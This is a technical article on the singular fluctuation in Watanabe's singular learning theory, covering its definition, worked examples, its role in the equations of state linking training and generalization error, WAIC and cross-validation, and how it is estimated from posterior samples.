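# Singular fluctuation in singular learning theory

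## What is the singular fluctuation?

The singular fluctuation, written ν, is a number in Bayesian statistics that describes how much a model's fit to individual data points still varies between plausible parameter settings once the data set is large. Sumio Watanabe introduced it in the late 2000s as part of singular learning theory, the branch of statistics he developed for models whose parameters the data cannot determine uniquely, such as neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models.

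The singular fluctuation ν is one of two central constants in singular learning theory. The other is the learning coefficient λ, which algebraic geometers already knew as the log canonical threshold. The singular fluctuation originated in learning theory, and its literature is much smaller. Together, the two constants determine the leading terms of a Bayesian model's training and generalization errors. The singular fluctuation also determines the expected size of the penalty in WAIC, Watanabe's criterion for comparing models.

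### Models, posteriors and the learning coefficient

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent data points from a true distribution q(x), which the statistician does not know. A statistical model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w with d components. The prior φ(w) is a probability distribution over parameters that the statistician picks as part of the model. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data to give the posterior. Watanabe works with a slightly more general object, the tempered posterior:

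posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · p(X₁|w)^β · … · p(Xₙ|w)^β

The exponent β is called the inverse temperature, a term from physics. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and a larger β concentrates the posterior on the parameters that fit the data best.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w lies from the truth:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

K is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. If no parameter reproduces the true distribution, we subtract the smallest attainable value so that K is still zero at the best parameters.

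A model is singular if different parameters can give the same distribution, or if its Fisher information matrix (which measures how sharply the distribution responds to small changes in w) fails to be invertible at some w. Otherwise it is regular. As n grows, the posterior of a regular model shrinks towards a single point and approaches a Gaussian shape. In a singular model, the best parameters can form curves or surfaces that cross one another, and the Gaussian approximation fails.

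The learning coefficient comes from the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

which is finite when z has a positive real part and extends from there to the rest of the complex plane, apart from isolated poles. All the poles are negative rational numbers. The largest of them is −λ. Less abstractly, the prior probability of the region where K(w) is below a small ε shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, so a small λ means that a lot of prior mass lies close to the best parameters. For a regular model λ = d/2. For a singular one it is often smaller.

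### The definition of ν

Take one training point. Different draws from the posterior give that point different log-probabilities, and those log-probabilities have a variance. The sum of these variances over all the training points is the functional variance:

V = Σᵢ { E[(log p(Xᵢ|w))²] − (E[log p(Xᵢ|w)])² }

where E is the average over the tempered posterior. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, then defines the singular fluctuation as

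ν(β) = lim (β/2) · E[V] as n → ∞,

where the outer average runs over all possible training sets. An earlier paper, *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007), reached the same constant by another route, as β times the limiting gap, scaled by n, between two kinds of training error.

The limit is a finite number above zero because two effects balance. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the variance at any one point falls roughly as 1/n, but there are n points to sum over. The limit measures how much disagreement about the data remains in the posterior however large n becomes.

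V differs from the spread of the parameters. A posterior can spread along a long valley of equivalent parameters without contributing to V, because every point in the valley gives each data point the same probability. Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, describes λ as a static exponent for how sharply the divergence vanishes near the best parameters, and ν as a measure of how much the posterior still moves along nearly flat directions in ways that affect prediction.

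The constant λ does not depend on the inverse temperature β, because the zeta function that defines it involves only K and the prior. In general ν does depend on β, since the functional variance is an average over the tempered posterior and multiplying it by β/2 does not remove the dependence. For regular models, the factor β/2 cancels the dependence exactly.

### A regular example

Let the model be a Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean a, where the true mean is 0 and the prior is flat over a wide interval. Then K(a) = a²/2. Near zero, the zeta integral behaves like the integral of |a|^(2z), which first diverges at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2.

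The tempered posterior for a is itself Gaussian (the ends of the interval stop mattering as n grows), centred on the sample mean x̄ with variance 1/(nβ). Write a = x̄ + δ. Up to a term without δ, the log-probability of the point Xᵢ is (Xᵢ − x̄)δ − δ²/2. Its posterior variance is (Xᵢ − x̄)²/(nβ) + 1/(2n²β²), and the sum over the points is

V = (1/β) · (1/n) Σᵢ (Xᵢ − x̄)² + 1/(2nβ²).

The average of the squared deviations tends to the true variance, which is 1, and the last term vanishes. So V tends to 1/β, and ν = (β/2)(1/β) = 1/2 at every temperature. With 100 data points and β = 1, the expected value of V is already 0.995. In a regular model that contains the truth, each of the d parameters contributes 1/2 in the same way, so ν = λ = d/2.

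### A singular example

Now let y = w²x + noise, where x and the noise are independent standard normal variables, the true w is 0, the prior is flat near 0 and β = 1. The model still has one parameter, but it enters only through its square, so w and −w give the same distribution. At w = 0 the Fisher information is zero. The divergence K(w) = w⁴/2 is flatter near its minimum than a parabola. The zeta integral now involves |w|^(4z) and first diverges at z = −1/4, so λ = 1/4, half the regular value.

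The log-likelihood of the whole data set, relative to w = 0, is w² Σ xᵢyᵢ − (w⁴/2) Σ xᵢ². Two things happen for large n. The sum of the xᵢ² is close to n, and the sum of the xᵢyᵢ is close to √n · ξ, where ξ is a standard normal variable that stands for the accidental correlation between input and noise in this particular data set. Put s = √n · w². The exponent becomes ξs − s²/2, and the flat prior on w turns into a density proportional to s^(−1/2). The limiting posterior is therefore

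density of s ∝ s^(−1/2) · exp(−s²/2 + ξs), for s > 0.

This does not become Gaussian, however much data there is. The leading part of the log-probability of point i is s · xᵢyᵢ/√n, which has posterior variance xᵢ²yᵢ² · Var(s)/n. Since xᵢ²yᵢ² averages to 1, V tends to the posterior variance of s for the given ξ.

That variance depends heavily on the accidental correlation ξ. It is about 0.13 at ξ = −1, 0.27 at ξ = 0 and 0.60 at ξ = 1. When the correlation is positive, the model can fit it with a small positive w², and for large ξ the posterior of s approaches a Gaussian with variance 1. When the correlation is negative, no value of w² fits it, so the posterior concentrates near zero and has little variance. Numerical integration over ξ gives a mean variance of about 0.346, so ν ≈ 0.173, compared with the d/2 = 1/2 we would expect from counting parameters.

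The example also shows that ν depends on temperature. The same integration gives ν ≈ 0.157 at β = 1/2 and ν ≈ 0.193 at β = 2. As β goes from 0 to infinity, ν increases from about 0.136 to 1/4, while λ stays at 1/4.

### Independence from coordinates

Neither λ nor ν depends on the choice of coordinates for the parameters. That choice is largely arbitrary, and a constant that changed with it would describe the notation more than the model. *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (Yamada and Watanabe, 2011) gives the rule for changing coordinates, which is to substitute w = g(u) in the model and replace the prior φ(w) with φ(g(u))|g′(u)|. The Jacobian determinant |g′(u)| is the factor by which g stretches volume. Both constants stay the same under this change, and algebraic geometers call such quantities birational invariants.

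The functional variance V consists entirely of posterior averages of log p(Xᵢ|w) and its square. Each average is a ratio of two integrals, and a correct change of variables doesn't alter an integral's value. V is therefore unchanged for every data set and every n, so its limit, which determines ν, is unchanged too.

Watanabe needs this property because his proofs depend on a change of coordinates. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees coordinates in which K becomes a simple product of powers, however complicated the set of best parameters is. Watanabe (2010) notes in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* that infinitely many such coordinate systems exist for the same K. The constants should not depend on which one is used.

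The part of the rule about the prior is easy to overlook. In the singular example, we can write v = w², so the model becomes y = vx + noise with v ≥ 0. The flat prior on w must then become a prior proportional to v^(−1/2). A flat prior on v gives a different model, with learning coefficient 1/2 instead of 1/4.

### What the theory assumes

The limit that defines ν exists under conditions given by Watanabe, including that the set of parameters is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Otherwise, infinity can itself act as a singularity. In his 2007 example, the regression function is a·sin(bx) and its true value is zero. If b can grow without limit, the sine wave can oscillate fast enough to follow any finite set of points, and the maximum likelihood estimate never exists.

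The log-likelihood ratio f(x,w) is the logarithm of the ratio of the best model's density at x to the density at x under parameter w. It must be analytic in w, meaning locally equal to its power series, for Hironaka's theorem to apply. It must also satisfy a moment condition, which keeps the averages finite. The prior may vanish in places, but only in the way an analytic function vanishes. Watanabe gives exp(−1/‖w‖²) as a prior that violates this condition. It is smooth, but so flat at the origin that if the origin is the true parameter, the errors may no longer shrink in proportion to 1/n.

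The last assumption, relatively finite variance, is the most substantive. It requires a constant c > 0 such that, near the best parameters, the average of f is at least c times the average of f². This means the log-likelihood ratio must not have large random noise where its mean is small. Regular models satisfy the assumption, as do singular models that contain the true distribution, but other singular models may not.

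Watanabe works out a case where the singular fluctuation ν does not exist. The true distribution is a standard Gaussian in the plane, centred on the origin. The model is a Gaussian of the same shape whose centre must lie on the curve (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). Near a = 0 this curve follows the unit circle very closely, so the candidate centres are almost equally far from the true one, and K(a) is only a⁴/2. But the candidates differ from one another by an amount of order a, and random noise in the data can push the posterior a long way along the curve. The expected functional variance then grows like n^(1/3), so it has no finite limit.

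### Which values are known

For regular models the answer is complete. If the model contains the truth, ν = d/2. If it does not, then λ is still d/2 but

ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix I is the average of the outer product of the gradient of log p(x|w) with itself at the best parameter, and J is the second-derivative matrix of the expected loss there. When the model contains the truth, I and J coincide and the formula reduces to d/2. The Gaussian example shows how the two constants come apart: if the data really have variance 4 and the model insists on variance 1, then I = 4 and J = 1, so ν rises to 2 while λ stays at 1/2.

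The 2010 cross-validation paper omits the ½ from this formula by mistake. Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, states the ½ explicitly, and the 2007 paper implies it. The 2010 paper also gives ν = d/2 when I = J, which contradicts the formula as printed, and another formula a few lines later is correct only with the ½.

For singular models, much more is known about λ than about ν. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) reports that mathematicians have worked out λ for layered neural networks, deep linear networks, convolutional networks, several kinds of mixture, matrix factorization, Boltzmann machines, hidden Markov models and latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model. Its section on ν gives explicit values only for the regular case. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression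 Problem* (2009) states that the connection between ν and the mathematics of singularities "is still unknown". In 2010 Watanabe wrote that λ was known for several singular models that contain the truth, "whereas ν is unknown". Plummer (2025) still finds the meaning of ν "comparatively opaque".

The 2010 remark is partly out of date, because Yamada and Watanabe presented the first concrete values for a singular case a year later. In their quasi-regular models, the parameters fall into g separate groups, and K behaves like the sum of the squares of g products, each formed by multiplying the parameters in one group. One example is y = ax² + b·tanh(cx) + noise, where the true values of a, b and c are all zero. The groups are {a} and {b, c}, so g = 2. If a quasi-regular model contains the truth and the prior is nowhere zero, then λ = ν = g/2. Both equal 1 in this example, whereas they would equal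 3/2 in a regular model with three parameters. This result holds because the products, suitably rescaled, have a Gaussian posterior in the limit, even though the parameters themselves do not.

The quasi-regular class is narrow. If ax² is replaced by ax in that example, the model is no longer quasi-regular, because tanh(cx) is nearly proportional to x for small c, which makes the two terms nearly interchangeable. The model y = w²x + noise is not quasi-regular either, because w² multiplies a parameter by itself. The model y = w₁w₂x + noise instead multiplies two different parameters, and their product can take either sign. This model is quasi-regular, and ν is 1/2.

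*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) covers single-parameter directions along which K vanishes like w^(2k). With a flat prior, the leading value of ν depends only on the integer k. No elementary formula is known for k of 2 or more, but Shirodkar computed the values by numerical integration and checked them against simulations with finite data. For k = 2, the value is 0.173, as in the worked example.

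| Case | λ | ν (at β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, contains the truth | d/2 | d/2 |
| Regular, does not contain the truth | d/2 | ½ tr(IJ⁻¹) |
| Quasi-regular with g products | g/2 | g/2 |
| One parameter, K ∝ w⁴ (k = 2) | 1/4 | 0.173 |
| One parameter, K ∝ w⁶ (k = 3) | 1/6 | 0.278 |
| One parameter, K ∝ w⁸ (k = 4) | 1/8 | 0.138 |
| One parameter, K ∝ w¹⁰ (k = 5) | 1/10 | 0.206 |

The last four rows rule out any simple rule for getting ν from λ. As k increases, λ falls steadily, while ν rises and falls. ν is larger for odd k because an odd power of w can be positive or negative and so can fit the noise in both directions, while an even power can fit it in only one. ν is below λ at k = 2 but above it at k = 3, 4 and 5. Neither of these results supplies a general formula for mixture models or many-layer networks, so ν has to be estimated by simulation for them, even though λ is often known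 exactly.

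## How does it connect training error with generalization error?

A Bayesian model fits its training data better than new data from the same source, because the training data shaped the posterior. For n data points, the expected gap is about 2ν/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. This holds for two ways of making predictions, and the difference between their errors measures the gap.

### The four errors

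Bayes estimation averages the distributions p(x|w) over the posterior and predicts with the average. Gibbs estimation draws a single parameter from the posterior and predicts with that. Let p₀ be the distribution in the model that is closest to the truth (the truth itself, if the model contains it), and let E be the posterior average. The errors at a data point x are

Bayes error = log p₀(x) − log E[p(x|w)]

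Gibbs error = log p₀(x) − E[log p(x|w)]

The generalization error is the average over new points from the true distribution, and the training error is the average over the n training points. Leaving out log p₀(x) turns an error into a loss, and we can compute the training loss without knowing p₀. Training errors are often negative because a fitted model can match the training points better than p₀ does.

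All four errors shrink in proportion to 1/n. The table gives the limit of n times each expected error, with values at β = 1 for the two worked examples. Watanabe proved these limits in 2007 for models that contain the true distribution. He extended them in 2009 to regular models that do not contain it, and in 2010 to singular models that do not contain it but have relatively finite variance.

| Error | Limit of n × expected error | Gaussian with unknown mean | y = w²x + noise |
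|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization | (λ − ν)/β + ν | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Bayes training | (λ − ν)/β − ν | −0.5 | −0.096 |
| Gibbs generalization | λ/β + ν | 1 | 0.423 |
| Gibbs training | λ/β − ν | 0 | 0.077 |

Both models have one parameter, but the singular one has half the Bayes generalization error and about a third of the gap between training and generalization error (0.346 compared with 1).

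### The equations of state

Write B_g, B_t, G_g and G_t for the expected Bayes and Gibbs errors, with g for generalization and t for training. In the table, generalization exceeds training by 2ν for both kinds of prediction, and Gibbs exceeds Bayes by ν/β in both generalization and training. We can therefore eliminate λ and ν:

B_g = B_t + 2β(G_t − B_t)

G_g = G_t + 2β(G_t − B_t)

These are the equations of state, and they hold up to terms smaller than 1/n. Watanabe took the name from physics because the equations have the same form for every true distribution, model and prior that his assumptions allow. They also hold for losses, since the expected loss of p₀ is the same on training data and new data. In that form, everything on the right-hand side comes from the training data.

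Subtracting one equation from the other gives a conservation law, G_g − B_g = G_t − B_t. Predicting with one parameter drawn from the posterior, instead of averaging over the posterior, increases the error by the same amount on new data as on training data. This law also holds for individual data sets as n grows, whereas the equations of state hold only on average over data sets. Watanabe showed that the equations imply no other conserved combination.

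### Where the two gaps come from

The gap between Gibbs and Bayes training error follows from a short expansion. Let ℓ = log p(Xᵢ|w) be the log-probability of one training point, which varies over the posterior. The Gibbs loss at that point is −E[ℓ] and the Bayes loss is −log E[exp(ℓ)]. For small variation,

log E[exp(ℓ)] = E[ℓ] + ½ Var(ℓ) + …

so the Gibbs loss is larger by half the posterior variance of ℓ. Averaged over the n points, the difference is V/(2n), because V is the sum of these variances. The next term in the expansion is of order n^(−3/2). Since the expected value of V tends to 2ν/β, the expected difference is ν/(βn), as in the table. A new data point has the same posterior variance on average, to leading order, which explains the conservation law.

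The gap between training and generalization depends on noise, and the model y = w²x + noise shows how. In that example s = √n · w², and ξ is the accidental correlation between input and noise. For large n the Gibbs errors on a given data set are

n × Gibbs generalization error = E[s²]/2

n × Gibbs training error = E[s²]/2 − ξE[s]

The gap is ξE[s], where E[s] is the mean of s under a posterior density proportional to s^(−1/2) · exp(β(ξs − s²/2)). The gap is positive on average because a larger ξ shifts the posterior towards larger s. Since ξ is a standard normal variable, integration by parts gives E_ξ[ξF(ξ)] = E_ξ[F′(ξ)], where F(ξ) = E[s] and E_ξ is the average over ξ. The derivative F′(ξ) is β Var(s), and Var(s) is the limit of the functional variance V. The average gap is therefore β times the expected functional variance, which is 2ν.

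Integrating by parts over s instead of ξ gives E[s²] − ξE[s] = 1/(2β) for every value of ξ. The left-hand side is the sum of the two Gibbs errors, and the right-hand side equals 2λ/β, since λ = 1/4. The two errors also differ by 2ν on average, so the expected Gibbs errors are λ/β + ν and λ/β − ν. Subtracting ν/β from each gives the expected Bayes errors.

Watanabe's general proof has the same two steps. In the coordinates from Hironaka's theorem, the log-likelihood ratio of the whole data set has the form t − √t · ξ(u), where t is n times the divergence K. The noise ξ(u) is now a random Gaussian function on the set of best parameters instead of a single number. Integrating by parts over t gives λ, and doing so over the noise gives ν.

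### What ν does not determine

In ordinary Bayesian inference (β = 1), the terms in ν cancel in the Bayes generalization error, leaving λ/n. The Bayes training error becomes (λ − 2ν)/n, so the gap between the two errors is 2ν/n.

A property specific to β = 1 explains this. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the whole data set averaged over the prior. The probability that ordinary Bayes assigns to the next data point is the marginal likelihood of n + 1 points divided by that of n points. Watanabe (2024) explains that the expected generalization error is therefore the increase in the expected negative log marginal likelihood from n to n + 1 points, minus the entropy of the truth. The part of the expected negative log marginal likelihood that depends on the singularity grows like λ log n, so one more point adds about λ/n.

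A model can therefore generalize well even when the gap between its training and generalization errors is wide. For example, the single-parameter model with K ∝ w⁴ has a generalization error of 0.25/n and a training error of −0.096/n. With K ∝ w⁶, the generalization error is lower, at 0.167/n, but the gap is wider because the training error is −0.389/n. When β ≠ 1, ν also contributes to the Bayes generalization error, which is [λ/β + ν(1 − 1/β)]/n.

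### WAIC and cross-validation

The gap between Gibbs and Bayes training loss is V/(2n), so the correction 2β(G_t − B_t) in the equations of state is the expected value of βV/n. Adding βV/n to the training loss gives the widely applicable information criterion:

WAIC = Bayes training loss + βV/n

The expected value of the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) equals the expected Bayes generalization loss, up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n. Computing WAIC requires only the log-probability of each training point under each posterior draw.

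In regular models, WAIC agrees with older criteria. If the model contains the true distribution, βV tends to the number of parameters d, which gives the penalty d/n in Akaike's information criterion (AIC). Otherwise, βV tends to tr(IJ⁻¹), the penalty in Takeuchi's information criterion. Watanabe proved in 2009 that βV differs from the usual estimate of this trace only by order 1/n, while each fluctuates by order 1/√n. In a singular model, J may have no inverse, so Takeuchi's penalty is undefined, but we can still compute V.

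Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the same loss by a different route. It removes one data point, forms the posterior from the others, scores the removed point, and repeats this for every point. Its expected value is exactly the expected generalization loss with n − 1 training points. At β = 1, removing Xᵢ amounts to dividing the posterior by p(Xᵢ|w), and the loss at that point becomes log E[exp(−ℓ)]. The two scores then expand as follows:

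Cross-validation at Xᵢ: −E[ℓ] + ½ Var(ℓ) − κ₃/6 + κ₄/24 − …

WAIC at Xᵢ: −E[ℓ] + ½ Var(ℓ) − κ₃/6 − κ₄/24 − …

Here κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of ℓ, which describe the shape of its distribution beyond the variance. The scores first differ at the fourth cumulant, and Watanabe used this to prove in 2010 that their difference is of order 1/n². At other temperatures the third-order terms also differ, and the difference is of order n^(−3/2).

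In regression, cross-validation requires the inputs to be independent and the outputs to be independent given the inputs, according to Watanabe (2024). WAIC requires only the second condition, but it relies on a large sample.

WAIC also has a link to WBIC, a criterion that estimates the negative log marginal likelihood. WBIC is the average of the negative total log-likelihood over the tempered posterior at β = 1/log n. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, showed that for WAIC at β = 1,

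n × expected WAIC = expected WBIC − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n),

up to terms that vanish as n grows. The last term is the singular fluctuation at WBIC's temperature. The equation could in principle give both criteria from one set of posterior draws, but λ is usually unknown. The estimate of λ that Hayashi and colleagues substitute has an error of order 1/√(log n), and multiplying it by log n leaves an error that can grow like √(log n). The ν term stays bounded, so this error can swamp it.

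### Low scores and high errors

Subtract the training loss of p₀ from the cross-validation loss to get a cross-validation error. Watanabe proved that at β = 1

Bayes generalization error + cross-validation error = 2λ/n,

up to terms smaller than 1/n. This holds for individual data sets, and it also holds with WAIC in place of cross-validation. Since 2λ/n is not random, a data set that gives a lower score than average gives a higher true error, by the same amount.

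The singular example shows why. The true w is 0, so any fitted slope is a mistake. When ξ = 1, the model fits the accidental correlation, and the true error is about 0.40/n, while WAIC estimates it as 0.10/n. When ξ = −1, the model fits almost nothing, and the true error is only 0.04/n, but WAIC estimates it as 0.46/n. In both cases, the true error and the estimate add up to 0.5/n, which is 2λ/n. The noise that raises the true error also lowers the training error, and WAIC's penalty does not fully correct for this.

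The scores are still right on average over data sets. Choosing the model with the lowest score reduces the generalization loss on average but does not guarantee the lowest loss for a particular data set. Watanabe's *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) proposes an adjusted cross-validation that avoids the inverse correlation. It is a weighted sum of the leave-one-out score on one part of the data and the score on a held-out part, so the model must train on fewer points.

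### Two experiments

In 2007 Watanabe tested WAIC on reduced rank regression, a linear network that multiplies the input by two matrices, with a narrow layer of H hidden units between them. The network had six inputs and six outputs, and the true map had rank 3, so models with H of 3 or more can represent it exactly. He drew 25 data sets of 500 points each and sampled the posterior at β = 1 with the random-walk Metropolis algorithm. Aoyagi and Watanabe had already derived λ for this model. In the table, WAIC is on the error scale, the d/(2n) column gives the value for a regular model with the same number of parameters, and the last column averages the two measured columns.

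| H | d/(2n) | λ/n | Mean generalization error | Mean WAIC | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0284 | 0.0251 | 0.0268 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.0308 | 0.0272 | 0.0290 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.0330 | 0.0302 | 0.0316 |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.0350 | 0.0314 | 0.0332 |

The generalization error follows λ/n and stays far below the regular value. WAIC is about 0.003 too low in every row, roughly the sampling error expected from 25 data sets. In every row, the generalization error is above λ/n, WAIC is below it, and their average is within 0.001 of λ/n, the value predicted by the inverse relation. The models with one and two hidden units cannot represent the truth. Their mean generalization errors were 6.215 and 3.013, and the corresponding WAIC values were 6.214 and 2.994.

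The 2010 experiment used a network with three inputs, three tanh hidden units and three outputs, for a total of 18 parameters. The true function needed only one hidden unit. Watanabe generated 100 data sets of 200 points and collected 2,000 posterior draws for each from ten Metropolis runs at β = 1.

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization error | 0.0264 | 0.0120 |
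| Bayes training error | −0.0511 | 0.0165 |
| Cross-validation error | 0.0298 | 0.0137 |
| WAIC, on the error scale | 0.0278 | 0.0134 |
| Generalization + cross-validation error | 0.0562 | 0.0071 |

Watanabe estimated λ at about 5.6 and ν at about 7.9. A regular model with 18 parameters would have 9 for both, so singularity lowered λ much more than ν in this network. The table gives the same estimates, since 200 times half the mean of the last row is 5.6, and 200 times half the difference between WAIC and the training error is 7.9.

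Cross-validation and WAIC had a correlation of 0.996 across the data sets. The correlation between WAIC and the true generalization error was −0.873. In the limit, the theory predicts that this correlation is −1 and that the sum of the two quantities is constant. At n = 200 the sum still varied, though less than either quantity.

The experiment also shows a benefit of computing the penalty from the data. If we knew ν and added the constant 2ν/n to the training error instead of V/n, the mean would be the same, but the standard deviation would be that of the training error, 0.0165, compared with 0.0134 for WAIC. V tends to be larger on data sets where the training error is unusually low, so adding V/n cancels part of the training error's fluctuation.

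### Where the relations can fail

The proofs do not cover singular models that neither contain the true distribution nor have relatively finite variance. One such model, which has no finite ν, is the earlier Gaussian whose centre must lie on a curve close to the unit circle, with the true centre at the origin. Watanabe showed that the errors in this example shrink like n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n, so none of the limits in the table of four errors applies. At β = 1 the expected Bayes generalization error is negative, because averaging over an arc of the curve moves the centre of the prediction inside the circle, closer to the true centre than any single parameter can put it.

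The equations of state still hold in this example, at the order n^(−2/3). A second derivation in the same 2010 paper explains why. In the posterior, the likelihood of a training point has exponent β and that of a new point has exponent 0. Raising a point's exponent from 0 to β lowers its expected Gibbs loss at a rate equal to the posterior variance of its log-probability. If that variance barely changes as the exponent rises, the total drop is β times the variance, which is βV/n on average. This derivation assumes only that the higher-order terms are small enough, and it doesn't use ν or the resolution of singularities.

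Watanabe checked that condition for this one example and suggested that a more general law might cover both kinds of model. He did not prove such a law, and his 2024 review still lists relatively finite variance among the assumptions. In practice nobody can check this assumption directly, because it involves the unknown true distribution.

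## How is it estimated, and which variance has to be measured?

The singular fluctuation ν is an average over all possible data sets in the limit of infinite data, but a statistician usually has one finite data set. The standard estimate uses the functional variance V of that data set:

1. Draw S parameters from the tempered posterior at a fixed β.
2. Compute the log-probability of each of the n data points under each draw, which gives a table with S rows and n columns.
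3. Take the variance of each column.
4. Add up the n variances to get V, and multiply by β/2.

### How much one estimate varies

Some of the error comes from using a finite number of draws. In the Gaussian example with unknown mean, all the columns vary almost in proportion to the drawn mean, so summing their variances doesn't average out the error. The relative error of V is about √(2/S), which is 14% for 100 independent draws and 3% for 2,000. Most samplers produce correlated draws, so they need more.

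The rest comes from the data set, and in a singular model it can persist however large n becomes. Watanabe proved only that V converges in distribution, so its limit can be random. In the model y = w²x + noise, for example, the limit depends on the accidental correlation ξ. V/2 tends to about 0.06 at ξ = −1 and 0.30 at ξ = 1, while ν is 0.173. The standard deviations and correlations reported for his 2010 network experiment imply that V averaged 15.8 across data sets, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Estimates of ν from single data sets would therefore have averaged 7.9, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. This variation is not a problem for WAIC, but it means that one data set gives only a rough estimate of ν.

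### Unreliable sampling and influential points

A sampler that explores only part of the posterior usually gives too small a V, because it misses parameters that predict differently. Missing an exact copy of a region already visited, such as the same network with two hidden units swapped, does not change the estimate, because both copies give every data point the same probability. Several chains stuck in different local optima can make V too large, because pooling their draws gives each optimum equal weight even if the posterior puts almost all its mass on one of them.

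For his 18-parameter network, Watanabe ran each chain for 100,000 steps before keeping any draws, then kept one in every 100. He restarted the chain ten times from new starting values to reduce the effect of local optima. He still warned that the accuracy depends on the model, the true distribution, the prior and the sampler.

Even with perfect sampling, V can fail to measure the gap between training and generalization error. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, found in simulations that WAIC becomes unreliable if the posterior variance of any point's log-probability exceeds 0.4. They did not derive this threshold from a theorem, but it fits the asymptotic theory, in which the average pointwise variance is about 2ν/(βn) and shrinks as data accumulate, so a point with a variance of 0.4 is far from that regime.

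Vehtari and colleagues' main example uses estimates of how much a test-preparation programme helped pupils in eight schools. The model gives each school its own true effect and assumes that the eight effects come from a common normal distribution. The researchers multiplied the estimates by factors from 0.1 to 4 and left the standard errors unchanged. WAIC agreed with exact leave-one-out cross-validation up to a factor of about 1.5, then began to fail as a pointwise variance passed 0.4.

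V levels off because, with a large factor, the schools share almost no information, so each effect depends on a single data point. The log-probability of that point is then −z²/2 plus a constant, where z is standard normal, and its variance is 1/2. Summing over the eight schools gives V a limit of 8 × ½ = 4. The cross-validation loss keeps growing, however, because the other seven schools provide less and less information about the one left out.

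Vehtari and colleagues recommend a different approximation, Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS). It approximates the removal of a data point by weighting each posterior draw by the inverse of the point's probability under that draw. A few large weights can dominate the estimate, so PSIS fits a Pareto distribution to the largest 20% and replaces them with smoothed values. The fitted shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is, and a value above 0.7 signals that the result may be wrong. In a regression on 21 days of data from an ammonia plant, one day's weights had infinite variance. Switching from normal errors to heavier-tailed Student-t errors reduced both k and the approximation error for that day.

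The usual advice now is to prefer PSIS to WAIC. The Stan Development Team's *Package 'loo'* manual recommends PSIS because it comes with diagnostics and error estimates. Release notes on CRAN, the archive of R packages, give a stricter limit on k when there are few draws, such as 0.67 for 1,000 draws and 0.5 for 100. ArviZ, a Python library, added a warning to its WAIC function based on the 0.4 threshold.

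Cross-validation also provides a check on V, because at β = 1, n times the difference between the cross-validation loss and the training loss has the same limit as V. In Watanabe's network, the averages were 16.2 from this scaled difference and 15.8 from V.

### Functional variance and total variance

The total variance is the posterior variance of the log-likelihood of the whole data set. It equals V plus the covariances between all pairs of different points, which need not sum to zero.

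In the Gaussian example, the log-probability of point i is (Xᵢ − x̄)δ − δ²/2 plus a term that doesn't depend on δ, where δ is the drawn mean minus x̄. When we sum over the points, the terms linear in δ cancel because the deviations from the sample mean sum to zero, so only −nδ²/2 varies. At β = 1, √n·δ is standard normal, so the variance of the summed log-probability is exactly 1/2 for every n, whereas V tends to 1.

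The two variances measure different effects of reweighting the data, where a point's weight is the exponent on its likelihood in the posterior. If we slightly raise the weight of point j, the posterior average of point i's log-probability changes at a rate equal to the posterior covariance between the two points' log-probabilities. V therefore adds up the effect of each point's weight on the fit to that same point, while the total variance measures how raising all the weights together affects the whole fit. In the Gaussian example, extra weight on one point pulls the posterior towards it, but extra weight on all of them leaves the centre at x̄ and only makes the posterior narrower.

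Raising every weight together is the same as raising β. The total variance is thus minus the derivative, with respect to β, of n times the Gibbs training loss. The part of that loss that depends on β has the expected limit λ/β − ν(β), so

expected total variance → λ/β² + ν′(β),

where ν′ is the derivative of ν with respect to β. At β = 1 the two variances compare as follows:

| Case | Functional variance (2ν) | Total variance (λ + ν′) |
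|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, true variance 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian mean, true variance 4, model variance 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| y = w²x + noise | 0.346 | about 0.28 |
| Watanabe's 2010 network | about 15.8 | about 9.2 |

For the network, Watanabe estimated λ at 5.6 and ν′(1) at 3.6.

### What goes wrong in DIC2

The choice of variance matters in practice because of the deviance information criterion (DIC), an older score for Bayesian models. One version, which Watanabe calls DIC2, adds twice the total variance, divided by n, to the Bayes training loss. At β = 1 the correct penalty is V/n on average, so DIC2 is correct only when V is twice the total variance. This holds for regular models that contain the true distribution, such as the one in the first row of the table.

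In the second row, the penalty should be 4/n, but DIC2 uses 1/n. The expected value of DIC2 on the error scale is −2.5/n, while the true generalization error is 0.5/n. The total variance doesn't reflect that the data are more spread out than the model assumes.

In the network, the DIC2 penalty is instead too large, averaging about 18.5/n rather than 15.8/n. DIC2 averaged 0.0415, compared with a true generalization error of 0.0264 and a WAIC of 0.0278. It also varied more between data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.0235 against 0.0134 for WAIC. Vehtari and colleagues likewise call the variance-based DIC penalty "notoriously unreliable" and attribute WAIC's greater stability to computing the variance separately for each data point.

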